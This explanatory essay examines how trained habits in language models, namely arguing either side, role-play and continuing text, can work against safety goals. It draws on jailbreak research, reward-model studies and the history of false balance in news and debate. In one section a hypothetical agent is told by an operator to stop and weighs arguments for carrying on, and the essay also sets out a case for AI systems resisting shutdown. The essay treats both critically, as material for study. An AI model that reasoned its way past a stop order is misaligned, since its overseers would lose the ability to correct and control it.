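# How AI models' trained habits of balanced analysis can be turned against their safety goals

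## The three habits, the safety goals and how training sets them at odds

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Developers turn such models into assistants like ChatGPT and Claude through several rounds of training, which leave the model with habits, or dispositions, that hold across many situations. Three habits account for much of what people value in an assistant. The first is balanced analysis, the tendency to set out the considerations on a disputed question and give each the weight its evidence deserves. The assistant also tends to take on a role when a user requests one, and to continue a text in the manner in which it began.

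Developers also train models to follow safety goals, such as not helping anyone do serious harm and not undermining human control over AI systems. The three habits can work against these goals. A model that readily argues any side can argue for something its safety training was meant to prevent, a model that plays roles can voice it, and a model that reasons at length can reason its way to accepting it. Security engineers call the features through which someone can make a system act against its purpose its attack surface. The three habits are part of a language model's attack surface, although developers trained them into the model because they are useful.

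### Where the habits come from

Training starts with pretraining. Developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and adjust its internal connections when it makes mistakes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model. For text, the task is to predict how a document continues. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this simple task teaches so much. To continue a worked multiplication, a model needs the method of multiplying. To continue a story about a man asked to recommend a former colleague for a job he wants himself, it needs some account of what he wants and what he will hide. A base model only continues documents, but learning to do so also gives it the ability to speak as many different people.

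A base model makes an awkward assistant because it may respond to a question with more questions. Marks and colleagues describe an early remedy in which developers formatted the request as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, in one case after fourteen sample conversations, and let the model write the assistant's next turn. The model was still continuing a document, but now one in which the next speaker was helpful.

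Developers go further by changing the model itself. In instruction tuning they train it on examples of requests together with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which one they prefer, and the developers then adjust the assistant towards responses that score well. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, give the rule by which the reward model learns. For a prompt *p*, a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻, training minimises the average of

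−log σ( *r*(*p*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*p*, *y*⁻) ),

where *r* is the score and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred response's score pulls ahead of the other. The formula has no term for balance, honesty or harm. Whatever the assistant learns about those comes from which responses people happened to prefer.

Developers state preferences about balance in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI summarises part of it as "defaulting to objectivity while being willing to explore any topic from any perspective". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, separately lists the two rules behind that phrase, which tell the model to assume an objective point of view and to present perspectives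 from any point of an opinion spectrum. A user therefore gets a fair overview under the first rule but can ask for one side's case under the second.

Some evidence suggests that traits a model acquires early are hard to remove with later training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits, using versions of the model saved early in pretraining. These directions still steered the same traits in the finished assistant, and later training mostly strengthened or weakened them. The experiment concerned character traits, so it is only indirect evidence about the habit of weighing sides, but it is consistent with the view that dispositions come from training rather than from any single instruction.

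Developers now train many models to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, improves results on hard problems because the model can break a task into steps and compare alternatives. It also lets the model carry out balanced analysis before the answer as well as in it. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser and a memory, so that it can pursue a goal with little supervision. An agent's reasoning leads to actions as well as prose.

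### Refusal training, and why one habit serves two kinds of user

Developers train safety goals into a model largely by the same method, but with different preferences. When answering a request would help someone do harm, the preferred response is the one that declines. This is why the standard dataset that Tanwar and Atanasova used has one set of comparisons for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Refusal training has a large effect on ordinary use. OpenAI reported that GPT-4, released in March 2023, responded to requests for disallowed content 82 percent less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

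Refusing is only a rough stand-in for a safety goal, though. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, describes a user with a nearly full disk who asks an agent to free as much space as possible. The agent shouldn't refuse, but to act safely it must leave the important files alone. Refusal training teaches a model how to respond to a type of request, while the safety goal is an outcome, and a model can fail to protect that outcome even when no request looks bad.

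Conversely, a request that looks fine can come from someone who means harm. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), a position paper, argues that the text a model receives contains neither the user's intent nor the user's authority, so training on requests and responses can teach only surface features that tend to accompany them. The paper concludes that no training of this type can make an agent's actions safe. That seems too strong in general, because earlier messages, the developer's instructions or a verified account often carry real information about who is asking and why. But the argument is hard to refute when two people send exactly the same text in the same setting, because the model has only one policy for that text and applies it to both.

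Suppose a share *h* of the people who send a given prompt mean harm, an answer to an honest user does an amount of good *b*, and an answer to a hostile user does an amount of harm *c*. Answering is the better policy when (1 − *h*)*b* is greater than *hc*. For directions to a weapon of mass destruction, *c* is so large that refusing is better even if almost everyone asking is honest. For an essay on a contested question, *c* is usually small and most people asking are students, writers or curious readers, so refusing would do more harm than good. Developers therefore keep the habit of arguing either side, even though a few people can misuse it.

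### Competing objectives

The standard account of how training produces this conflict comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), a study of jailbreaks, which are reworded requests that get a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. *Jailbroken* points out that developers train an assistant to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and that these objectives can conflict. An attacker can word a request so that a refusal would be a bad continuation of the text or would break an otherwise harmless instruction, and the model sometimes complies despite its safety training. The paper calls this competing objectives. It also names a second cause, mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand a request in a form for which it never learned to refuse.

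The researchers tested 30 methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own safety tests. Asked plainly, GPT-4 answered 3 percent of the requests and Claude answered none. For each of the 32 requests, at least one method got an answer from GPT-4 and at least one got an answer from Claude. On another 317 requests not used to design the attacks, at least one of the three best methods succeeded on 96 percent with GPT-4 and 99 percent with Claude. The scoring counted any on-topic answer, accurate or not, so these figures measure how often the models failed to refuse but give little indication of how dangerous the answers were. A smaller comparison provides better evidence for the explanation itself. One method that relied on instruction following worked on 25 percent of the requests with GPT-4, but on none when the researchers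 reversed its instructions and kept its form.

The results for Claude v1.3 may best show the limits of simply training a habit away. Anthropic had apparently trained the model against harmful role-play, and every role-play attack failed. But the model also refused a harmless control request under the same role-play framing, which meant losing part of a useful habit, and other kinds of attack still worked.

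Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve the problem. They examined the training objective of InstructGPT, GPT-4's forerunner, which rewarded preferred responses but also penalised drift from the earlier model and poor prediction of ordinary text. The objective therefore traded safety off against other aims, whatever the model's size. They suggested that developers might have to build values in from pretraining onwards. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) takes up that idea, arguing that an assistant whose character comes from fragments of many speakers in the training text may inherit values that nobody chose.

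The diagnosis was a hypothesis in 2023, and Wei and colleagues could test it only from outside, on models whose training was secret. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described it as prominent while calling the reasons for these failures "insufficiently understood". Tanwar and Atanasova have since tested it more directly by training 54 reward models, some on helpfulness comparisons, some on harmlessness and some on both. The mixed models reproduced only 57 to 62 percent of the correct judgments that at least one specialist had made. That figure probably overstates the damage, because the two kinds of specialist often lean in opposite directions, which makes their combined total hard to match. On the helpfulness tasks, the mixed models stayed within about eight points of the helpful-only ones. The evidence from inside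 the models is more persuasive. Nearly half of the units associated with the two goals were shared between them, and copying the activity of those shared units into a mixed model pushed it one way when the activity came from a helpful specialist and the opposite way when it came from a harmless one. All of the models were small, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, so it is unclear how far these results apply to leading systems.

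Plaut's experiments with agents give a more mixed picture. Plaut trained four small open-weight models (models that anyone can download) for safety, helpfulness or both, and scored them on simulated tasks with tools. Across all the training recipes, gains on one measure came with proportionate losses on the other (R² = 0.77), even when models were trained on both at once, as we would expect if the two objectives compete. Yet 84 percent of the gain from safety training survived a later round of helpfulness training, much more than earlier work on chat models had suggested. The training data also included agents that scored highly on both, typically by gathering information first and then offering the user clear options. The trade-off therefore seems to describe what this kind of training finds, and does not show that a safe and helpful policy is impossible.

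Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, add that alignment training appears to reorganise a model internally, making its capacity to produce harmful answers more separable from its other abilities. This suggests that safety training changes more than surface behaviour, even though the model's refusals remain brittle.

Attacks have become much harder in practice, though unevenly so. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in late 2025, said that its testers had found ways past the safeguards of every system they tried, but that the expert time needed for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that it had tested four leading models on chemical, biological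 and cyber misuse. Two held against every attack, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one that worked reliably would cost more than $14,000. The other two were broken for under $300. FAR.AI credits the stronger results to layered defences, which can include filters on inputs and outputs and monitors that read a model's reasoning, as well as refusal training. Much of the improvement may therefore come from safeguards outside the model, while the tension between its habits and its safety goals remains. Filters also work best on recognisable kinds of dangerous content and help less when the content is an ordinary argument.

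### One request, three uses

A user might ask a model for the strongest case that AI systems should be free to resist shutdown. In a competent answer, the model might argue that stopping a system mid-task can itself do damage, that the people giving the order may be mistaken or have no right to give it, and that switching off a system could wrong it if it had interests. None of this is secret or dangerous to read. But the conclusion directly conflicts with a safety goal, because the ability to stop an AI system is among the plainest forms of human control over it.

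A debate student might ask for this because she has been assigned the proposition side. She knows she is getting half of the argument, and an opponent will answer it in front of a judge who hears both sides. A novelist might want the same paragraphs as a speech for a machine. The views would then be the character's, and the novelist could use the plot to prove them wrong.

In the third use, nobody asks for an argument. An AI agent is partway through reorganising a company's files when an operator tells it to stop. In its chain of thought, the agent lists considerations that include the same three points, perhaps in the same words. No opponent replies, and quite possibly nobody reads the list until later. The list helps determine whether the agent then stops or carries on.

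A person reads the essay and the speech and decides what to do with them, but the agent acts directly on its list. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* proposes asking whether an agent did the task, whether it stayed within its authority, and whether it rejected hostile control. The second question matters most for the agent in the example, because an operator who says stop has withdrawn the authority to continue, however good the case for continuing. According to the paper, the usual measure, which records only whether a model refused or complied, omits this question.

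An attacker could also combine these uses by obtaining the essay in one conversation and placing it among the documents an agent reads in another. A developer could respond by training models never to write the case. The student and the novelist would then lose something valuable, much as honest users of Claude v1.3 lost harmless role-play, and an agent could still reach the same conclusion in its own reasoning without being asked. The alternative is a model that writes the essay well, gives the character a good speech, and stops when its operator tells it to, even with the list in front of it. It is unclear whether a model can keep the habits without the vulnerability.

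## Balance, even-handedness and false balance

People use "balance" to mean several different things, and a model can do well at one while failing at another. Whether a model can keep its habit of weighing sides without having it turned against its safety goals depends partly on which kind of balance it has learned.

An answer gives a balanced analysis if it weighs each consideration by its evidence, so it will favour one side whenever the evidence does. A model is even-handed if its answers to mirrored requests from opposing sides, such as "argue for this tax" and "argue against this tax", are equal in quality and engagement. False balance is presenting two positions as comparably supported when the evidence strongly favours one.

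Suppose a user asks whether the government should raise taxes on the wealthy. The answer depends partly on facts, such as how much revenue the increase would bring in and how much investment it would discourage. But two people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree, because one cares more about reducing inequality and the other about letting people keep what they earn. A balanced answer would give the facts, explain both views and leave the choice to the user. If two other users asked for persuasive essays on opposite sides, a model could write both equally well without misleading anyone, as long as it got the facts right. Balanced analysis and even-handedness are compatible here, which is probably why people rarely distinguish between them.

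Balance and even-handedness can conflict on a question such as whether human activity is warming the climate. A balanced answer is yes, with an account of the evidence and perhaps a few sentences on why natural causes don't explain the warming. Giving human and natural causes equal space and credit would be false balance. Now suppose two users ask for essays, one arguing each side. If the model writes two equally convincing essays, it is being even-handed, but the essay against human causes will mislead anyone who takes it for an account of the evidence. If it writes a strong essay for human causes and a thin, heavily qualified one against, it is being faithful to the evidence but not even-handed.

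False balance can also occur in answers to questions of value. If nearly every careful study found that a particular tax rise would bring in money, an answer that treated its effect on revenue as unknown would be falsely balanced, even though whether to pass the tax would remain an open question.

### The rules developers set

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec sets out rules on balance and false balance, with worked examples (OpenAI, 2025). Under its default of objectivity, an assistant asked a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. Fundamental violations of human rights are an exception, so an assistant asked whether slavery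 should be legal should say clearly that slavery is wrong. Where several significant views exist, the assistant should give the strongest arguments for each and allocate attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

That last phrase joins two standards that can conflict, since a widely held belief may have little evidence behind it. On plainly factual questions, the instruction to follow the evidence presumably takes priority, but it is less clear what an assistant should do when a question is only partly factual.

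Under the Spec, the assistant should also answer directly and avoid "false neutrality" where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective. OpenAI's example is a user who asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. The assistant should say yes rather than begin by calling it a complex question with many perspectives.

Under the separate rule on requests for one side, the assistant should write an argument for limiting city buildings to three storeys, and should defend taxes when a user says that taxes are bad and asks it to change their mind. It should also write a case for Stalin as a good leader, though OpenAI's sample answer opens with a reminder that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths. A developer building a product on the model can have it answer every question as an opponent of affirmative action. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know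 the developer has changed the default.

In August 2026, OpenAI updated the Spec to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*). In October, it reorganised the whole document around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Objectivity remains a strong default, according to a Taiwanese news report (林, 2026, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*). Users and developers can still explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what a user would like to hear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them philosophically and practically similar.

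According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, stay factually accurate, and make the best case for most viewpoints on request. Anthropic's standard for making that case is the Ideological Turing Test, which a speaker passes by describing each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. Claude should also try to represent multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, which implies that it need not do so where consensus exists.

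Anthropic puts these instructions in the system prompt, the text that Claude receives before each conversation on the company's own site. It also uses reinforcement learning to reward responses that fit a set of written character traits. One trait is that a reader should be unable to tell whether Claude is conservative or liberal. Another is that Claude does not write rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". A model that followed this second trait strictly probably couldn't also make the best case for a viewpoint on request, though a lot seems to depend on how "unduly" is interpreted.

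### What Paired Prompts measures

Anthropic published a test of even-handedness, Paired Prompts, along with these rules in November 2025. It consists of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, mostly from US politics, with the two requests in each pair coming from opposing sides. Some ask for an argument or a persuasive essay, and others for a story, a joke, an opinion or an evaluation of the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three scores:

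- Even-handedness is the share of pairs in which both requests got helpful answers, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would count against a model.
- Opposing perspectives is the share of responses that acknowledge the other side through caveats, counterarguments or expressions of uncertainty.
- Refusals is the share of requests that the model declined.

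Gemini 2.5 Pro (97 percent), Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94) scored close together on even-handedness, ahead of GPT-5 (89) and Llama 4 Maverick (66). The figures for opposing perspectives were much lower, at 46 percent for Opus 4.1, 35 for Sonnet 4.5, 34 for Grok 4 and 31 for Llama 4. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9 percent, compared with 5 for Opus 4.1, 3 for Sonnet 4.5 and almost none for Grok 4.

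One worry is that a Claude model graded Claude's answers. Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar exercise. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 and Claude differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer merely observed that the issue was complex and that people disagreed about it, whereas Claude failed such pairs. Claude's reading seems better, since giving one side only generalities is a common way of being unfair to it, but Llama 4's very low score partly reflects that choice. Anthropic also ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt and the other models with one, and it has found that system prompts can appreciably affect the results.

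A larger limitation is that none of the scores measures accuracy. Anthropic lists factual accuracy among Claude's duties, but Paired Prompts compares two answers only with each other, not with the evidence. Some of the prompts ask what research supports a position. If one side of a dispute has far more good research behind it than the other, an honest model will give that side a fuller answer and lose marks for even-handedness. A model that padded the weaker side's answer would score higher, so the test can reward false balance when the evidence is lopsided.

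This matters for safety because Paired Prompts cannot detect justification on demand, the habit of arguing for whatever conclusion someone requests. A model that argued equally well for anything, without complaint, would score close to 100 percent on even-handedness and close to zero on refusals. The opposing perspectives score might catch some of this, because mentioning the other side warns the reader, but a caveat shows only that the model can identify another side. A tester would have to include both sound and unsound conclusions to find out whether the model can tell them apart. The test also looks at only one reply to one short request, so it shows little about what happens when a user keeps pressing.

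Newer tests fill few of these gaps. Anthropic kept a section on political even-handedness in a later system card, its report on a new model's capabilities and safety. OpenAI's main 2026 result covers its whole rulebook, the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) used 596 prompts to test 225 clauses of the Spec, with GPT-5 Thinking grading the answers. GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. The paper reports results by major section of the Spec, which does not isolate objectivity, and with fewer than three prompts per clause on average, it could hardly have measured objectivity precisely. The prompts are everyday requests, with no attempts to trick the model.

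*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, tested 16 models against their developers' published rules, again with models as judges. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. This is weak evidence because it comes from one model in one audit, but we would expect it if willingness to argue any side also makes a model easier to use for propaganda.

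### How balance failed in news reporting

Journalists had trouble with balance long before AI developers did. The usual norm is that reporters covering a dispute should present the views of legitimate spokespeople for each side and give them roughly equal attention. This is useful in politics because it limits a reporter's ability to favour one party. It also saves work. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) cites earlier research that describes balance as a substitute for checking whether claims are valid, which a typical reporter has neither the time nor the expertise to do.

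Boykoff and Boykoff examined how this norm affected coverage of global warming in four leading US newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. They found 3,543 news articles from 1988 to 2002, took roughly every sixth one, and coded the resulting 636. They compared the coverage with the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, which had concluded that humans were contributing to the warming.

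Of the 340 articles that dealt with the cause, 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations could explain everything. Another 35 percent presented both sides but emphasised the human contribution, an approach the researchers considered closest to the science. About 6 percent emphasised doubts about the human contribution, and about 6 percent reported only that contribution. In 1988 and 1989 most coverage matched the scientific view. From 1990 it differed from that view by a statistically significant margin every year, even as the IPCC grew more confident.

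The researchers attribute the change to the growing politicisation of the issue and to a small group of sceptics who became regular sources for reporters. Some of this was planned. In 1998 the press obtained a draft proposal by a group of oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy organisations that had met at the American Petroleum Institute's office in Washington. The group intended to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views, train them in public relations, and spend $600,000 on reaching science writers, editors and television correspondents. It would measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. A reporter who followed the norm of balance and quoted the sceptics would therefore count as a success, even without concluding that they were right.

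The tobacco industry had used the same approach decades earlier, as the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe in their book *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). As evidence mounted in the 1950s that smoking causes cancer, US cigarette companies paid for research and publicity that made the question still seem open, and they pressed journalists to report both sides. A 1969 internal memo at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson included the line "Doubt is our product." Oreskes and Conway found that a few of the same scientists took part in both campaigns. The physicist Frederick Seitz, for example, directed a research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds and later helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, which disputed the evidence on global warming.

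It is less certain how much harm the coverage did. Boykoff and Boykoff studied newspaper articles and did not measure readers' beliefs. The journalist John Fleck, on his blog Inkstain, pointed to surveys in which most Americans accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate, despite years of balanced articles. False balance may have done more to make the issue seem less urgent, or to give politicians a reason to call for more research, than to change people's minds about the cause.

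A language model is open to a similar campaign. Under the Spec, the attention a view gets depends partly on how widely it is accepted, and a model that searches the web has to judge acceptance largely from the pages it finds. Someone who published enough articles disputing a finding might therefore get the dispute into the model's answers without persuading anyone, including the model, that the finding was wrong. Unlike a reporter, a model can read a full scientific assessment in moments, so it has less reason to use balance as a substitute for checking. But it also answers far more people than any one reporter does, and a single bad habit would affect all of those answers.

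### Who decides what is settled

To avoid false balance, someone must decide which questions the evidence has settled. Critics of Boykoff and Boykoff raised this problem at once. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Journalistic Balancing Act?* called the study "a case for censorship in favor of special interests". The institute was not a neutral party, since Boykoff and Boykoff had named it among the industry lobby groups that influenced US climate policy, but its objection could still be valid.

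The objection is stronger when applied to AI, because a few developers would be deciding for a very large number of users, and technology companies have decided badly before. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that said the virus behind COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, while investigations into the virus's origin were still under way. The claim may well be false, but Facebook had treated an open question as settled. OpenAI seems aware of this danger where values are concerned. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI does not train models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

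Developers cannot avoid the decision by treating every view equally, though. An editor who gave natural causes of climate change as much space as human ones was also judging the evidence, and doing it poorly. A rule of equal treatment also lets outsiders make much of the choice, since anyone who can pay for a spokesperson can get a settled question treated as two-sided.

A better reply separates disputes of fact from disputes of value. The journalist Ross Gelbspan, whom Boykoff and Boykoff quote, argued that giving both sides equal weight is a fundamental check on bias in political and social issues but causes trouble when reporters apply it to science. A reader commenting on the essay *On OpenAI's Model Spec* considered OpenAI's approach well-intentioned but crude, and similarly wanted models to be acutely aware of the difference between facts and values instead of presenting both sides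 by default.

This narrows what a developer has to decide. On a question of fact, the developer can train a model to report how strong the evidence is and who has assessed it, and outsiders can check the answer and show if it is wrong. On a question of value, the model can explain the main positions and leave the verdict to the user. A model can also express degrees of evidence. Facebook had to choose between removing a post and leaving it up, but a model can describe one explanation as likely and another as possible, and identify what finding would change that assessment.

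The distinction has limits, as another of Boykoff and Boykoff's findings shows. They also coded 367 articles on what to do about global warming and found that 78 percent gave balanced coverage to responses ranging from cautious and voluntary to urgent and mandatory. They counted this as bias too, arguing that scientists agreed on the need for immediate, mandatory action. In *Boykoff Revisited* (Inkstain, 2008), Fleck accepted that they had found significant problems in how journalists described the science, but objected that they had confused what scientists had found with what ought to be done. Fleck is right, and of the two figures, only the 53 percent is good evidence of false balance. Climate scientists can say what will probably happen at a given level of emissions, but whether to accept the cost of preventing it, and who should pay, also depends on values.

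Two researchers studying this problem blurred the line between disputes over facts and disputes over values, and a model will sometimes blur it too. Most policy questions involve both kinds of dispute, and people on each side have reasons to misdescribe them. A campaigner may present a preference as a scientific conclusion, while a company may present a finding it dislikes as a matter of personal freedom. A model has to separate the factual parts of a question from the value judgments before it can treat each properly, and there may be no neutral way to do that.

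Some questions of value are also settled, at least for practical purposes. OpenAI has its assistant say that slavery and genocide are wrong, and few people would want it to present both sides. The difference between fact and value cannot explain why these questions are closed while those about euthanasia and taxation are open, so OpenAI has to draw that line itself. It has sought advice through pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, but OpenAI concedes in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that these studies do not yet reflect broad perspectives.

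The distinction also helps little when a user explicitly asks for one side, such as an essay against a settled finding, because it concerns how a model should answer a question and the user hasn't asked one.

A model's own safety goals fit the scheme worst of all. Whether an AI system should let people shut it down is partly a question of value, and thoughtful people disagree about some versions of it. A model that treated this question like one about euthanasia would present the strongest arguments on each side and withhold a verdict. That is a reasonable way to answer a curious user, but an agent whose operator has just told it to stop must either stop or continue. In OpenAI's Model Spec, the rules on objectivity are defaults that a user can change, while the highest rules, including a ban on undermining the chain of command, apply whatever a user or developer says. The assistant may discuss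 the reasons for a prohibition as openly as any other controversial subject, but the prohibition still applies during the discussion.

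## Arguing without conviction: the dispute over debating both sides

When a user asks an assistant to argue one side, the assistant defends a conclusion it might not give as its own answer. People do the same in courtrooms, classrooms and debating clubs, and have long disagreed about whether the practice is honest and how it affects the person arguing.

In the first chapter of the *Rhetoric*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle says that a speaker should be able to argue persuasively on either side of a question, but should not actually do both, because one must not persuade people of what is bad. The speaker needs this ability to see how the matter really stands and to answer an opponent who argues unfairly. Aristotle accepted that someone could do great harm by misusing it, but he thought the same was true of strength, health, wealth and the command of an army. He also believed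 that true and better positions are naturally easier to argue for. If so, preparing both cases tests them, because the speaker will find fewer good arguments for the worse one.

John Stuart Mill defended something similar in *On Liberty* (1859). "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," he wrote, because a person who cannot answer the opposing reasons has no ground for preferring either opinion. Mill thought people had to hear those reasons from someone who believed them and defended them in earnest, not just in summary from their own teachers. Yet where an important truth had no opponents, he wanted people to imagine some and give them the strongest arguments that a skilful devil's advocate could invent. Both camps in the later American dispute could have quoted him, since his views suggest that an argument loses something when the speaker does not mean it, but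 is still much better than none.

Aristotle's rule allows practice on both sides but forbids persuading people of the worse one. The rule's implications are less clear for a student debater, who argues an assigned side as well as possible in front of a judge. Theodore Roosevelt thought this kind of debating was bad for students. Rivkin, in *Words and Gestures in an Uncrowded Room*, quotes Roosevelt's view that colleges should turn out young men with ardent convictions, rather than ones skilled at arguing "for right or wrong as their interest bids them".

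### The China topic of 1954

American college debaters argue a single national topic all year. By the 1950s, most tournaments had each team argue the affirmative in half of its preliminary rounds and the negative in the other half, a format called switch-side debating. The 1954–55 topic was whether the United States should diplomatically recognize the communist government of China. Nearly every team would therefore have to argue for recognition, at a time when Senator Joseph McCarthy's hunt for communists had made such views dangerous to hold.

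Some colleges refused. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The College* (1954) reported that West Point, Annapolis and the Merchant Marine Academy had banned the topic because US policy was firmly against recognition. *'See It Now' May Picture Winstead* (1954), in Wake Forest College's student newspaper, Old Gold & Black, added four teachers' colleges in Nebraska to the list and said Roanoke College in Virginia was reportedly refusing to argue the affirmative.

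The colleges had different reasons. The Army did not want cadets debating a controversial subject on which the country had already settled its policy. The *New York Times* pointed out that this was also true of farm subsidies, which the Army had offered to let them debate. The Navy said that arguing the affirmative would amount to upholding the communist party line, expose students to misrepresentation and give the communists a propaganda device. Roanoke's coach considered it dangerous for his debaters to take the affirmative, with some reason, since a congressman had warned a Duke University debater that "quotations from your statements may embarrass you for the rest of your life". According to The Harvard Crimson's *Debating Danger* (1954), educators at three midwestern schools feared that discussing the topic might pollute their students' minds.

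Only the last of these worries is about how arguing affects the person who argues. Roanoke worried about how other people would later treat the student's words, and the Navy also worried about how an enemy could use them. The Army worried about the speaker's position, since an officer in uniform partly speaks for the government. A reply to one of these worries may not answer the others. For example, telling the audience that a coin toss decided the sides may protect the student's reputation, but it doesn't stop the student from being persuaded.

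Most of the debating world defended the topic. Karl Wallace, the president of the Speech Association of America, refused to change it. The Princeton debaters condemned the bans as "an ominous imitation of the methods of the Kremlin", and the broadcaster Edward R. Murrow covered the dispute on his television programme. These defenders mostly argued that students should be free to debate the subject, and said less about whether tournaments should make students argue against their own beliefs. The bans had stopped students from arguing for a policy that their government adopted in 1979, when the United States recognised the People's Republic of China.

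### Murphy's argument

Richard Murphy, a teacher of speech, took up the question of belief in "The Ethics of Debating Both Sides", published in *The Speech Teacher* in January 1957. Greene and Hicks, in *Debating Conviction*, describe it as a widely read challenge to the practice. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. Debate is a form of public speaking.
2. A public statement is a public commitment, so speakers should study and discuss a question until they know where they stand, and then take that stand.
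3. Someone who argues for a proposition without believing it therefore makes a commitment they do not hold, which is unethical.
4. Switch-side tournaments require every debater to argue for the proposition in some rounds and against it in others.
5. Such tournaments therefore make an unethical act a condition of taking part.

Defenders of the practice mainly attacked the first premise. They described debate as a kind of laboratory in which students could safely try out arguments and beliefs. By the 1950s this described most tournament rounds fairly well, because a single expert judge had replaced the large public audiences of earlier debates. The title of Nicholas Cripe's reply later in 1957, "Debating Both Sides in Tournaments Is Ethical", limits the claim to tournaments. But whether an occasion is public depends on who ends up hearing the speech, which the speaker does not control. The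 congressman who wrote to the Duke student plainly thought that a tournament speech could follow its speaker into public life.

The second premise seems too strong. An actor makes public statements all evening without committing to any of them, and so does a teacher who presents an opponent's theory in the first person. A statement commits the speaker when they put it forward as something they believe, and listeners can usually tell from the setting whether they are doing so. If everyone in the room knows that sides were assigned at random, nobody can infer a speaker's view of China from their argument for recognising it, and nobody is deceived. Murphy's premise does hold for listeners who don't know this, such as someone who reads one paragraph of the speech in a newspaper.

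The rest of the second premise, that people should settle their view before speaking, conflicts with Mill's position. On his account, students who have never had to argue the other side do not yet know where they stand, or at least not why. Arguing both sides could then be part of the study that Murphy wanted students to finish before speaking. Greene and Hicks describe the controversy as a dispute over whether debaters should have a conviction before they argue or should use debate to form sound ones.

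The third premise depends on the second and is much weaker once no one is deceived. Someone might still defend it by arguing that insincere argument damages the speaker, by weakening their convictions or their habit of meaning what they say. This defense is closer to Roosevelt's complaint, but it is a claim about psychology, which reasoning about the meaning of public statements cannot establish.

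Murphy's strongest objection was to the requirement that students argue both sides. A student who objected deeply to one side had to argue for it or stay away, and it is hard to see why learning to debate should require that choice. The requirement was also partly a matter of convenience. Greene and Hicks note that some tournaments let teams of four debate one side only, but these tournaments needed equal numbers of affirmative and negative teams to run efficiently. A tournament could therefore have met Murphy's objection while still assigning sides to everyone else.

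Murphy's argument supports the conclusions that speakers should not argue insincerely to people who will take them at their word, and that organisers should not compel anyone to argue against their conscience without a good reason. It does not show that arguing both sides is wrong in general.

### From the position to the method

Dennis Day gave the most ambitious reply in "The Ethics of Democratic Debate" (1966). Earlier defenders had mostly argued that switching sides was permissible because it was only an exercise. Day thought that citizens could have a duty to argue for positions they reject. A democracy decides by debate, and its decisions are only as good as the arguments people hear. If nobody who believes a position can or will argue for it well, someone else should. Practice in arguing against their own convictions makes people better at this. Day, who saw too much conviction as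 a greater threat to democracy than too little, thought this practice also protected them against fanaticism.

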